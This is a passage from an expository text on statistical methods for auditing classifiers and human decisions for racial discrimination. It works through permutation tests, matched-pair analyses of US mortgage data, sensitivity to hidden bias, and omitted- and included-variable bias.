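An auditor who doubts that the chances are equal can estimate them. In the conditional permutation test, which Berrett and colleagues introduced, an arrangement of labels comes up more often if the covariates make it more likely. Pimentel and Huang apply the same idea within matched sets. For a pair with propensity scores e₁ and e₂, the first person receives the Black label with probability

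o₁ / (o₁ + o₂), where o = e / (1 − e)

If the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, so the first person receives the label in 69% of shuffles instead of 50%.

Small covariate imbalances can greatly affect the result. Suppose that in each of the 44 pairs with different decisions, the approved applicant's covariates imply a 54% chance of being white and the refused applicant's imply 46%. Shuffling would then assign the white label to the approved applicant 58% of the time. The chance of 30 or more white-only approvals would rise from 1.1% to about 11%, making the evidence of discrimination much weaker.

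Pimentel and Huang found a similar but smaller effect in a study of genetic damage in 21 welders, each matched with a worker in another occupation. In most pairs, the welder's age, race and smoking habits made him slightly more likely than his match to be a welder. Uniform shuffling gave a one-sided p-value of 0.015, and weighted shuffling gave 0.029. A two-sided test at the 5% level would have rejected the null hypothesis only with uniform shuffling.

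Weighted shuffling depends on an accurate model of the labels. Pimentel and Huang simulated datasets of 1,000 people with ten covariates, in which linear models of both treatment and outcome were wrong. Calipers, regression adjustment and weighted shuffling all produced far too many false positives, though fewer than uniform shuffling alone. Weights based on recorded covariates also cannot correct for an unrecorded one, so the analysis should include bounds on hidden bias.

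### Equal rates as the null hypothesis

An auditor may want to test a weaker claim, such as that a classifier has the same error rate for both races. Two groups can share an error rate and differ in many other ways, so shuffling race labels no longer shows how much their error rates would differ by chance. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) shows how this misleads fairness audits and proposes a remedy.

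Each simulation had two groups of 200 people. The classifier should have labelled 80% of group A positive, but only 20% of group B. It missed 10% of these people in each group, so its false-negative rates were equal. A permutation test at the 5% level still found a difference in 12.2% of 10,000 simulations.

The reason is that group B's rate is based on about 40 people and group A's on about 160, which gives the difference between the rates a standard deviation of about 5.3 percentage points. After shuffling, each group has about 100 such people and the standard deviation falls to about 4.2, so ordinary chance differences look too large by comparison. DiCiccio and colleagues correct this by studentising, or dividing each difference, observed or shuffled, by an estimate of its own standard error. With this correction, the false-positive rate fell to 4.9%. A simple bootstrap, which resamples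 people within each group instead of shuffling labels, had a false-positive rate of 10.8%.

The error can be much larger. DiCiccio and colleagues ran FairTest, an auditing package that uses a permutation test without this correction, on simulated data in which a sensitive attribute was uncorrelated with a model's errors. At the 5% level, it reported a correlation 75% of the time. Studentising also makes sense for an all-else-equal audit if the null hypothesis is that race has no effect on average, because race could still affect individual decisions under that hypothesis.

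### Power and many sub-groups

Small sub-groups provide little evidence on their own. With three Black and three white applicants, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if the classifier approves all three white applicants and refuses all three Black ones, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Pooling the sub-groups helps, but a sub-group in which everyone receives the same decision contributes nothing to the test.

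The 200-pair audit also has limited power. With 44 pairs that received different decisions, the result is significant only if they split at least 29 to 15, a gap of 7 percentage points. If the true gap were 5 points, the auditor would detect it only about a third of the time. The choice of statistic affects power too. *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding sub-groups in which a model performs badly, compared a permutation test with a fluctuation test, which looks for systematic drift in the errors. In simulations with moderate differences between two groups, the permutation test had almost no power, while the fluctuation test detected some of the differences. Both tests examined model errors without matching on covariates, so the result may not carry over to matched applicants.

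Testing many sub-groups separately creates the opposite problem. An auditor who tests 100 of them at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms if race affects nobody. If the tests are independent, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the sub-groups she flags to at most 5%. She sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/100, and flags the k sub-groups with the smallest p-values. Yashwant and colleagues used this correction, which raised one of their p-values from 0.00008 to 0.0032.

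Alternatively, the auditor can record the largest standardised gap in any sub-group after each shuffle, and compare the largest observed standardised gap with these values. This accounts for the search across sub-groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) found that an ordinary t-test can go wrong when software has searched for the groups, in this case a tool that looks for clusters of people whom a model treats differently. In simulations with no real difference, the t-test often gave false positives, while a permutation test kept the false positive rate to the intended 5%.

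Statistical significance also depends on sample size, so it is a poor guide to whether a gap is serious. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* criticises audits that apply one fixed threshold to every group, because they flag noise in small intersectional groups and miss real disparities in larger ones. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes flagging groups with excessive disparities from certifying groups whose disparities are not significant. Groups with little data are the easiest to certify this way. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) instead test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance. They offer one procedure that limits false accusations and another that limits missed violations.

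If the outcome is a score, the auditor can also use shuffling to estimate the size of the effect. She subtracts a trial effect, say 3 points, from every Black applicant's score and repeats the test. If race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, the trial values that the test does not reject form a confidence interval for the effect.

### Gaps that cancel

The average gap can be zero even when sub-groups have gaps in opposite directions. Suppose two sub-groups each have 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. In one, the classifier approves 53% of Black applicants and 47% of white applicants, and in the other the rates are reversed. The gaps of +6 and −6 points average to zero, so the p-value for the average is 1.

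The auditor can avoid this by squaring the gaps, or taking their absolute values, before combining them. In this example, fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would produce a sum of squared gaps as large as the observed one. Chen and colleagues describe a statistic of this type, which averages the absolute gaps across bins. However, it is less sensitive than the ordinary average to a small gap that runs in the same direction in every sub-group.

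Effects can also cancel out within a sub-group, in which case comparing approval rates will not detect them. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, essentially describe a case where half of the applicants to every department would get in only if they were male and the other half only if they were female. Both sexes then have a 50% admission rate in every department, although sex decides every case. Such cancellation cannot happen among people who match on every input of a fixed classifier, since they all have the same two potential outcomes, but it can happen with human decisions or missing inputs.

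Bhadane and colleagues conclude that failing to reject the null hypothesis leaves the question of fairness undecided. This applies to the original analysis of the Berkeley data in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, where Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found no significant differences between the sexes within departments and inferred that the admissions committee showed no pattern of discrimination. When Bhadane and colleagues also allowed for hidden common causes of department choice and admission, the data still did not settle the question.

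### Absolute differences and same-race pairs

Taking absolute values pair by pair, instead of sub-group by sub-group, creates a different difficulty. Ghoba and Colaner (2021), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, measure counterfactual unfairness, or CFU, over n matched pairs as

CFU = (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ(b) − ŷᵢ(w)|

where ŷᵢ(b) and ŷᵢ(w) are the model's predictions for the Black and the white member of pair i. These are two different people who match only approximately, so their predictions will usually differ a little even if the model ignores race. The absolute value turns every difference into a positive number, and the average cannot fall back to zero.

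For example, suppose the predicted chances of approval within a sub-group follow the same normal distribution for both races, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Two people drawn at random differ by 3.4 points on average, so CFU is 0.034. If the model takes 1 point off every Black applicant's prediction, CFU rises only to 0.035. The average signed difference, which depends on whose prediction is higher, changes from 0 to 1 point.

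Shuffling cannot supply a baseline for CFU, because swapping the race labels in a pair leaves the absolute difference unchanged, so every shuffle gives the same CFU. In the 200-pair audit, the decisions differ in 44 pairs, so the average absolute difference is 44/200, or 0.22. It would still be 0.22 if half of those 44 pairs had favoured each race.

The auditor can get a baseline by pairing white applicants with each other, and Black applicants with each other, matched on the same covariates. If same-race pairs have a CFU of 0.034 and mixed pairs have 0.035, almost all of the measured unfairness comes from imperfect matching. Ghoba and Colaner do not report this comparison. The audit by Yashwant and colleagues also lacks a baseline, because no version of the résumés changed the wording without changing a protected characteristic. Candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places out of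 100 when their résumés changed. All nine versions scored slightly higher than the neutral one, so the added text may itself have affected the ranking.

Same-race pairs are a fair baseline only if they are matched as closely as the mixed pairs. When most applicants are white, white applicants will usually have closer matches among other white applicants than Black applicants have in either group. A baseline from white pairs alone would then be too low, and the auditor would mistake some of the effect of poorer matching in mixed pairs for an effect of race. She can reduce this problem by setting the same caliper for all pairs and checking that the remaining covariate differences are similar in same-race and mixed pairs.

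## Matched and randomised pairs in US mortgage data

Ghoba and Colaner used CFU to score models they had trained on US mortgage records. They also applied the hypothetical randomisation to the training data by randomly swapping outcomes between matched Black and white applicants. They concluded that balanced data do not guarantee a fair model. Their results do not support this conclusion, because any unfairness CFU registers in a model that never receives race can only come from imperfect matching.

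### The applications and the pairs

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), a 1975 law, requires most US lenders to report the mortgage applications they receive, including the applicant's race and income and the lender's decision. Ghoba and Colaner used the records from 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and kept only home-purchase applications from Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. There were 3,186,974 of these, including 362,652 from Black applicants. Lenders approved 89.8% of the white applications and 76.7% of the Black ones, a raw gap of 13.1 percentage points.

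The researchers matched on seven covariates, using coarsened exact matching for the three that are continuous.

| Covariate | Rule for a match |
|---|---|
| Sex, state, type of loan, lien status | Same category |
| Income | Same bin, with cuts at $32,000, $53,000, $107,000 and $374,000 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Same bin, with cuts at 0, 20, 30, 36, 40, 45, 50 and 60% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | Same bin, with cuts at 40, 60, 79, 81, 90 and 100% |

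The debt-to-income ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, and the loan-to-value ratio is the debt secured on the property as a share of its value. Lien status records whether the lender would be repaid first if the property were sold. The researchers say they also binned age but list no age variable.

Ghoba and Colaner found a white match for 339,849 of the Black applications, or 94%. The rate is this high partly because the bins are wide enough for an applicant earning $110,000 to match one earning $370,000. The racial gap in approvals narrowed after matching but did not close, and they attribute the remaining gap to race alone.

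To check the matching, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict race from the seven covariates. They used three-quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The forest's AUC was 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC is the chance that the forest gives a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen white applicant. The researchers took this result as evidence that the matched data contained no significant proxy for race.

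### Four ways to train a model

Ghoba and Colaner then trained models for two tasks, predicting whether the lender approved an application and predicting the interest rate. They compared four versions of each:

- "All features" uses every feature, including race, and all the applications outside the test set.
- "No race" is the same except that the model does not receive race.
- "Matched" leaves out race and trains only on the matched pairs.
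- "Matched and swapped" also randomises the outcomes. With probability 0.5, the two applicants in a training pair exchange outcomes, so if the lender approved only the white applicant, the training data may record that it approved only the Black one.

They left the outcomes in the test pairs unchanged. The table gives each model's CFU on those pairs, as a probability for approvals and in percentage points for interest rates.

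| Version | Approval, neural network | Approval, random forest | Interest rate, linear regression | Interest rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.0771 | 0.0366 | 0.1124 | 0.0317 |
| No race | 0.0224 | 0.0042 | 0.0244 | 0.0316 |
| Matched | 0.0236 | 0.0074 | 0.0229 | 0.0297 |
| Matched and swapped | 0.0249 | 0.0063 | 0.0218 | 0.0217 |

Dropping race cut CFU by 71% to 89% for three of the models. It made almost no difference to the random forest that predicted interest rates, which suggests that this forest had hardly used race.

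For approvals, matching and swapping brought no further improvement. Both matched versions had slightly higher CFU than the version that only dropped race, although the comparison is imperfect because the unmatched models trained on about six times as many applications. For interest rates, matching and swapping together lowered the random forest's CFU by about a third and the linear regression's by about a tenth.

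### Identical pairs always have zero CFU

Two results follow from the definitions alone, and they change what these figures mean. The first concerns models that do not receive race.

Suppose Dana is Black, Erin is white, and the two have the same value on every input the model uses. Both earn $80,000, live in the same state and want the same type of loan, and so on. Write x for these shared inputs and f for the trained model. Since race is not an input, the model's prediction is f(x) for Dana and f(x) for Erin, say a 0.85 chance of approval for each. Their contribution to CFU is

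|f(x) − f(x)| = 0

If every pair is like this one, CFU is zero for any f, however it was trained. Even a model trained on the decisions of a lender that refused every Black applicant would score zero, as long as it did not receive race as an input. The only exception is a model that draws random numbers when it predicts, which an ordinary trained random forest or neural network does not do.

Now suppose Dana earns $60,000 and Erin earns $100,000. They still match under Ghoba and Colaner's rules, because both incomes fall between $53,000 and $107,000. If the model raises the predicted chance of approval by 0.1 percentage points for each extra $1,000 of income, it gives Dana 0.83 and Erin 0.87. The pair now contributes 0.04 to CFU, although changing the race on either application would not change its predicted chance of approval.

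The figures in the last three rows of the table must therefore come from differences in the other inputs, such as incomes at opposite ends of a bin. This is clearest for the random forest that predicted interest rates, which had a CFU of 0.0316 without race and 0.0317 with it, so nearly all of its apparent unfairness was present when race could not have affected the predictions.

The check on the matching also shows that the covariates still differed systematically by race inside the bins. The forest that predicted race had an AUC of 55%. This is low, but if the two members of every test pair had been identical, they would have received the same score. Black and white applicants would then have had identical sets of scores, and the AUC would have been exactly 50%.

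### What swapping outcomes changes

The second result concerns the swap. Return to the identical Dana and Erin, and suppose that the lender refused Dana and approved Erin. A learner that does not receive race has two rows of training data:

(x, refused) and (x, approved)

After the swap, Dana's row has the approval and Erin's has the refusal:

(x, approved) and (x, refused)

These are the same two rows in a different order, so the swap adds no information. A linear regression would produce exactly the same model. A random forest or neural network might come out slightly different, but only because its training involves random choices and may depend on the order of the rows.

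Swapping would affect a learner that is given race as an input. If the training data contained many pairs like Dana and Erin, the learner would associate being Black with refusal without the swaps, but not with them. Both of Ghoba and Colaner's versions that train on matched pairs leave race out, so the researchers tested swapping only where it could have no effect if the matches were exact.

Swapping does have an effect when matches are inexact, though of a different kind. Suppose again that Dana earns $60,000 and Erin $100,000. Before the swap, the higher income goes with the approval, and afterwards it goes with the refusal. Over many pairs, random swapping removes any link between approval and the income differences within pairs. The learner then fits a flatter relationship between income and approval, so its predictions for the two members of a pair become more similar and CFU falls.

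This probably explains why swapping lowered the interest-rate forest's CFU from 0.0297 to 0.0217 but the linear regression's only from 0.0229 to 0.0218. A forest can fit small differences inside a bin, which swapping turns into noise. A linear regression fits a single slope across all incomes, and that slope depends mostly on differences between pairs, which swapping does not change.

The randomisation test avoids this side effect because it exchanges race labels instead of outcomes. The two exchanges are equivalent for identical applicants, but not for Dana, who earns $60,000, and Erin, who earns $100,000.

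Swapping removes the association between race and outcome within pairs but does not undo any discriminatory decision, although Ghoba and Colaner also write that it guarantees the removal of all racial bias from the data. Suppose there are 100 identical pairs, and lenders approved 90 of the white applicants and 78 of the Black ones. The swaps leave the total at 168 approvals among 200 applicants, so a model that doesn't use race predicts an 84% chance of approval before and after. If the 12 extra refusals were discriminatory, they are still in the data, spread across both races, and the model has learned a stricter standard for everyone with that profile. This standard will affect Black applicants more if they are more likely than white applicants to have such a profile.

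### Whether balanced data can fail to produce a fair model

Ghoba and Colaner's main evidence that balanced data are not enough is that CFU stayed above zero after matching and swapping. But the data were balanced only to within the width of the bins, and the same models would have scored zero with exact pairs. Even that score would not have shown that the data had made the models fair, because any model that doesn't use race as an input scores zero with exact pairs.

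Their claim could still be true of counterfactual fairness in Kusner's sense. A model trained on perfectly balanced pairs could violate that kind of fairness by relying on income. CFU cannot detect this violation, because the researchers treat matched pairs as the counterfactuals in Kusner's definition, but exact pairs measure the contrast between races with everything else held equal.

Their other evidence is that every model was less accurate for Black applicants. The approval forest without race, for example, had an AUC of 0.811 for white applicants and 0.762 for Black ones. (The AUC here measures how well the model ranks approved applications above refused ones.) Within identical pairs, however, the model would make the same predictions for both races, so any difference in AUC would have to come from the lenders' decisions. Lenders might have discriminated, or they might have relied more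 on something missing from the data when judging Black applicants. Either would make their decisions about Black applicants harder to predict from the seven covariates.

Comparing models with and without race is more informative. In three of the four columns, CFU was several times as high when the model was given race, a larger difference than leftover income differences seem to explain. Models trained to imitate lenders' decisions therefore learned to treat similar Black and white applicants differently when given race. Leaving race out removed most of the measured difference for these models.

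### Credit scores and the choice of lender

Credit score appears in Ghoba and Colaner's causal graph but not in their data, because the public HMDA files omit it. The omission does not matter for an audit of their own models, which never received a credit score, but it matters a great deal for their claim that the approval gap remaining after matching is due only to race. The lenders who made those decisions had credit scores and could have used them. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) lists five things that lenders mainly look at: credit history, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, job stability and savings. Ghoba and Colaner's seven covariates include only two of these.

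Two matched applicants in the same state may also have applied to different lenders, one of which refuses far more people of every race. Using about 2.8 million home-purchase applications from 2024, García and Garriga estimate that Black applicants were 13.9 percentage points more likely to be refused than white applicants with similar incomes, loan amounts and loan types. The gap fell to 7.8 points when they also compared applicants within the same lender. So over 40% of the gap among these similar applicants reflects where people applied, which Ghoba and Colaner's matching could not account for.

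García and Garriga say the 7.8-point gap is between applicants who also have the same debt-to-income ratio. However, their results table appears to include that ratio only in a separate estimate, which does not compare applicants within lenders and gives a gap of 11.1 points. Controlling for both the ratio and the lender could give a gap smaller than 7.8 points.

García and Garriga also estimate that, under the method's standard assumptions, unrecorded factors would have to be about 37% as strongly related to race and refusal as the recorded ones to account for the whole within-lender gap. They consider this plausible because one such factor, the credit score, is so important to lenders. The gap therefore accurately describes who gets refused, but the public data cannot show how much of it is discrimination.

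### Mortgage decisions since 2019

The raw gap has grown since the year Ghoba and Colaner studied. García and Garriga report that in 2019 lenders refused 10.5% of white and 23.3% of Black applicants for loans to buy a home to live in. These rates are almost the same as Ghoba and Colaner's. By 2024 the rates were 12.1% and 27.2%, and the gap had widened from 12.8 to 15.1 percentage points.

NCLC's *Denial Rates and Homeownership Rates by Race Ethnicity Sex and National Origin* (2025), which covers loans for all purposes, including home improvement, shows a different trend over a longer period. The gap between Black and white applicants' refusal rates was 16.4 percentage points in 2004, peaked at 22.8 in 2008 and was 13.4 in 2024. Because refusals became less common for everyone, a Black applicant was still about twice as likely as a white applicant to be refused in 2024.

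The racial gap in interest rates has moved the other way. According to García and Garriga, the median rate on new home-purchase loans in 2019 was 4.25% for Black borrowers and 4.12% for white borrowers. In 2024 it was 6.50% for Black borrowers and 6.62% for white borrowers. These medians exclude failed applicants, so they could shift because lenders changed their prices or because different people got loans.

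Meehan and Park's *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (2025) analysed more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. After controlling for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighbourhood, it reports that Black borrowers were 78% more likely than white borrowers to be refused. If this figure is an odds ratio, as their type of regression normally produces, a Black applicant would face a refusal rate of about 20% where a similar white applicant faced 12%. This difference is close to García and Garriga's within-lender gap.

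Meehan and Park also found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely to leave an application incomplete and 13% more likely to withdraw one. García and Garriga's refusal rates exclude withdrawn applications. An audit limited to completed decisions measures a second-stage effect and would miss any discrimination that led people to give up before a decision.

Most large lenders use software to assess applications before a human underwriter makes the final decision. Some of the most relevant evidence for classifiers concerns this software, which scores the applicant's credit, income, assets and collateral, then recommends approval or further review. In 2024, among applicants whom the software recommended for approval, lenders refused 14.0% of Black applicants and 5.3% of white applicants. The gap was 6.6 percentage points when comparing applicants to the same lender with García and Garriga's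 controls.

Missing credit scores may explain less of this gap, because the software had already taken credit into account. But its "approve" category includes applicants who barely passed as well as those who passed easily. If more Black applicants barely passed, underwriters who found a problem in the paperwork would have had more reason to refuse them. García and Garriga leave open whether the gap reflects such legitimate factors or different treatment. Either way, the gap arises after the software's recommendation, so it is not evidence of whether the software discriminates.

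Wide sub-groups also weaken a recent audit of mortgage lending in Chicago. In *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026) used an algorithm to sort nearly all of 103,481 applications from 2023 into five clusters by income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. In one cluster, lenders refused 44.8% of Black applicants and 20.3% of white applicants. The researchers argue that the clustering variables cannot explain this gap because both groups belong to the same cluster. But the cluster contains 15,680 people, so its Black and white members could have quite different incomes and debts, as Dana and Erin do. The data again lacked credit scores.

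Rathod and his co-authors flag a cluster when a group's approval rate is less than 80% of the white rate, a rule of thumb from US discrimination law. Ranking clusters by this ratio can give a different order from ranking them by the gap in percentage points. In a cluster of heavily indebted applicants, lenders approved 15.1% of Black applicants and 23.2% of white applicants, so the rule flags the cluster. In a cluster of better-off applicants, they approved 75.0% of Black applicants and 91.0% of white applicants, which passes, although the percentage-point gap is about twice as large.

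The same study tests a method for choosing income bins so that each has nearly the same racial make-up. With five bins of equal size, a racial group's share of a bin differed from its share of all applicants by as much as 9.6 percentage points. The method reduced this maximum difference to 8 points, but only by making the bins very unequal in size. Such bins may help with other analyses, but they would not improve a matched comparison, because a similar racial make-up across bins does not make the applicants within a bin more alike.

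*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) prepares its training data using an assumed causal graph instead of matched pairs. Its data are 83,808 applications from Wisconsin in 2022, with race, loan amount, loan purpose, debt ratio, age and gender as variables. Using a graph avoids wide bins, but the results depend on that graph, and the data also lack credit scores.

In June 2026, the FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, released the newest official data, which cover 2025 and include records from 4,782 institutions. Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, counts 13.5 million applications for all types of mortgage. Lenders gave the debt-to-income ratio as a reason in 42% of refusals of home-purchase loans, up from 35% in 2021. Zillow compared metropolitan areas using 2025 figures and found that racial differences in income and debt tend to be larger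 where homes are cheaper. Matching by state, as Ghoba and Colaner did, would therefore combine places with larger and smaller gaps between the two groups of applicants.

The growing importance of debt also affects where an auditor should set the bin boundaries. García and Garriga find that the refusal rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points when the debt-to-income ratio reaches 50%. Ghoba and Colaner's bins have a boundary at 50%, so they do not pair applicants from opposite sides of the jump, whereas a bin from 45% to 55% could.

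## Omitted covariates and covariates that carry discrimination

Matching on more variables can help when a covariate is missing, as credit scores are from public mortgage data, but it can also hide real discrimination. Some covariates are themselves products of discrimination, and others have no bearing on whether a borrower will repay. Matching on either kind can make a discriminatory classifier look fair.

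### How a missing covariate creates or hides a gap

Suppose an auditor matches applicants on credit score but does not know their debts. If low debt raises the chance of approval by the same amount for both races, then

gap she finds = effect of race + effect of low debt × (share of Black applicants with low debt − share of white applicants with low debt)

Statisticians call the second term omitted-variable bias. In the earlier example, the model ignores race, and 60% of the high-scoring Black applicants and 80% of the high-scoring white applicants had low debt. This bias accounts for the whole gap there, since 100 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −20 percentage points.

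Omitting a covariate can also make discrimination look smaller than it is. Suppose a model approves 90% of white applicants with low debt and 50% of those with high debt, and its approval rates for Black applicants are 10 points lower at each level. Branch staff have discouraged Black applicants with high debt from applying, so 80% of the Black applicants have low debt, compared with 60% of the white applicants. The model then approves 72% of Black applicants and 74% of white applicants. An auditor who omits debt finds a gap of −10 + 40 × (0.8 − 0.6) = −2 points, although the effect of race is −10 points.

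Gaebler and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated their stylised case, in which the prosecutor sees only the arrestee's race and criminal history and the officer's report. In the simulation, officers see 30% of white people and 20% of Black people taking part in a drug deal. But they are 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person who behaves the same way, so the Black people they arrest are less likely to have been dealing. The officer's report states whether the person was dealing, and is biased against Black arrestees. A report of dealing raises the chance of a charge by 20 percentage points, and being Black raises it by 20 to 40 points, depending on the version of the simulation.

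The researchers generated 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias. When they controlled for the criminal history and the report, their estimates centred on the true effect, and between 94% and 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained it. Discrimination in the arrests and reports did not change this. When they left out the report, they underestimated the prosecutor's discrimination in every combination, and only 1% to 30% of the intervals contained the true effect.

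The simulation's settings imply a small underestimate, about 2 percentage points against a true effect of at least 20. Under these settings, the reports describe about 58% of white arrestees as dealing, compared with 47% to 50% of Black arrestees, and multiplying this difference by the report's 20-point effect gives the bias. The intervals missed the true effect because each dataset started with 100,000 people, which made the intervals too narrow to allow for even this error.

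### Charging decisions in a real county

Gaebler and colleagues then studied real felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large US county. Their analysis of race covers 25,918 arrests. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. They used a regression to control for the alleged offences, criminal history, place and time of the incident, whether a weapon was involved, and other details. The researchers estimated that being Black lowered the chance of a charge by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 0.2. In a separate analysis, they found that prosecutors charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than similar women.

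The data omit some of what prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence. To find out how much this could matter, the researchers used a method by Cinelli and Hazlett. It describes an unrecorded factor by two numbers, each between 0 and 1. R²_Y is the share of the unexplained variation in charging decisions that the factor would explain, and R²_Z is the corresponding share for race. The most that adding the factor could change the estimate is

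standard error × √( d × R²_Y × R²_Z / (1 − R²_Z) )

where d is roughly the number of arrests. The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. A factor that explained 1% of the remaining variation in both race and charging could therefore move the estimate by about 0.8 points, enough to cancel it. One that explained 5% of each could move it by about 4 points.

An analyst still has to decide how strong a missing factor could plausibly be, and Gaebler and colleagues use the recorded covariates as a guide. A factor as strong as criminal history could not reverse the sign of the race estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offences or the police district could. In the most extreme case they consider, the missing factor is as strong as all the recorded covariates except the alleged offences combined. The effect of being Black could then exceed 13 percentage points.

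A change of sign matters little when an estimate is this close to zero, since −0.8 and +0.8 points are both small effects. The size of the effect that omitted covariates could hide matters more. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race had a limited effect on charging in this county, which is reasonable unless prosecutors relied heavily on something unrecorded that also differed a good deal between Black and white arrestees with similar cases. The conclusion may not hold elsewhere. They cite a study of nearly 40,000 federal defendants that found disparate treatment in charging, and a San Francisco study that found little.

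### Rosenbaum's Γ

For matched pairs, auditors can use the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma), a limit on how far hidden differences may shift each member's odds of having the white label. If Γ is 1, both members are equally likely to have it, as in a fair lottery. If Γ is 2, one member's odds may be up to twice the other's, so that member's chance of having the white label is at most two in three. In general, the highest chance is Γ/(1 + Γ).

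In the example with 200 pairs, 44 pairs received different decisions, and the white applicant was the one approved in 30 of them. The worst case for the auditor is a hidden difference that always makes the approved applicant more likely to be white. The one-sided p-value is then

p = Σₖ₌₃₀⁴⁴ C(44, k) × (Γ/(1 + Γ))ᵏ × (1/(1 + Γ))⁴⁴⁻ᵏ

| Γ | Highest chance that the approved applicant is the white one | One-sided p-value |
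|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 0.011 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 0.025 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 0.047 |
| 1.3 | 56.5% | 0.078 |
| 1.5 | 60.0% | 0.170 |

The p-value rises above 0.05 at a Γ of about 1.21. If the auditor doubles the p-value to allow for a gap in either direction, the result stops being significant just above 1.1. This is weak evidence. If white applicants have somewhat better credit scores than the Black applicants they are matched with, omitting those scores could easily shift the odds this much.

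With ten times as many pairs and the same split, 300 to 140, the one-sided result would remain significant until Γ reached about 1.8. Even more pairs with this split could raise that threshold, but not above 30/14, or about 2.1, because a hidden bias of that size would produce the split by itself.

Khademi and colleagues tried values of Γ from 1 to 10 on their matched comparisons of men's and women's earnings. The result held for values up to 4.5 with full matching, and for every value tested with the other methods. If these figures are right, only a very strong hidden factor could explain the earnings gap.

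They also call their stop-and-frisk results robust, up to a Γ of 3 for full matching, 8.5 for nearest-neighbour matching with a caliper, and 10 for the other two methods. This is not reassuring, because none of those estimates was significant to begin with, and raising Γ can only increase the worst-case p-value. A hidden factor could still be masking discrimination in arrests, for example if the white men police stopped had done something more serious that the records do not show. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to work out how much hidden bias it would take to mask an effect of a given size.

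### Hidden causes and counterfactual fairness

An auditor who tests for counterfactual fairness relies on a whole causal model, so she needs a different check. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, return to the problem of predicting law students' first-year averages. They start from a model in which race affects both earlier grades and LSAT scores, grades also affect LSAT scores, and no hidden factor affects both. If this model is right, a predictor that uses only the unexplained parts of the grades and scores is counterfactually fair. But something unrecorded, such as private tutoring, might raise both. Their method has four steps:

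1. Fit the model without a hidden cause, and train the predictor on the unexplained parts of the grades and scores.
2. Assume that the unexplained parts have a correlation of, say, 0.3, as they might if they shared a hidden cause, and refit the causal model.
3. Use the refitted model to calculate the grades and score each student would have had if their race had been different.
4. Run the original predictor on these new values and average the squared change in its predictions.

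They call this average "counterfactual unfairness" (CFU). Ghoba and Colaner use the same name for a different measure, which compares matched people and uses absolute differences. An auditor can repeat the steps with larger correlations to see how quickly the predictor stops being fair. Someone who knows the subject then has to judge how large a correlation is plausible. With three or more covariates, an algorithm searches for the combination of correlations, within a chosen limit, that gives the largest CFU.

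On the law-school data, the predictor's unfairness rose quickly at small correlations and then slowly between 0.1 and 0.9. The pattern was similar in a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the researchers predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. On both datasets, the predictor scored better than two ordinary predictors, one of which used race.

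In this last comparison, the researchers measured how far the fair predictor's predictions changed with race, but for the ordinary predictors they instead measured how far predictions were from the fair predictor's. An ordinary predictor could therefore score badly just by being more accurate. The results show how the fair predictor responds to one kind of hidden cause, but they do not establish that it is fairer than the alternatives.

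### Explaining a real problem away

An auditor who controls for every available covariate, to avoid omitting one that matters, can hide discrimination. Suppose a bank's model approves 90% of applicants who have an account there and 50% of those who do not. The bank's branches are mostly in white neighbourhoods, so 70% of the white applicants have an account, compared with 30% of the Black applicants. The model approves 78% of white applicants and 62% of Black applicants. If the auditor matches on having an account, this 16-point gap disappears.

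Now suppose that account holders are no more likely to repay than anyone else. The model then rejects good borrowers for a reason unrelated to lending risk, and most of the harm falls on Black applicants. The matched comparison correctly shows that changing an applicant's race would not change the decision, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that the gap is justified.

A covariate that discrimination has shaped, such as the loan officer's reliability rating in an earlier example, has the same effect. Suppose officers rate 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants as reliable, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. If the model approves the applicants rated reliable, approval rates differ by 20 points, but matching on the rating reduces that gap to zero.

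The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this problem included-variable bias. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. In 1955 the company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. Ayres pointed out that an analyst who controlled for education would have shrunk the racial gap by controlling for the requirement that the workers were challenging.

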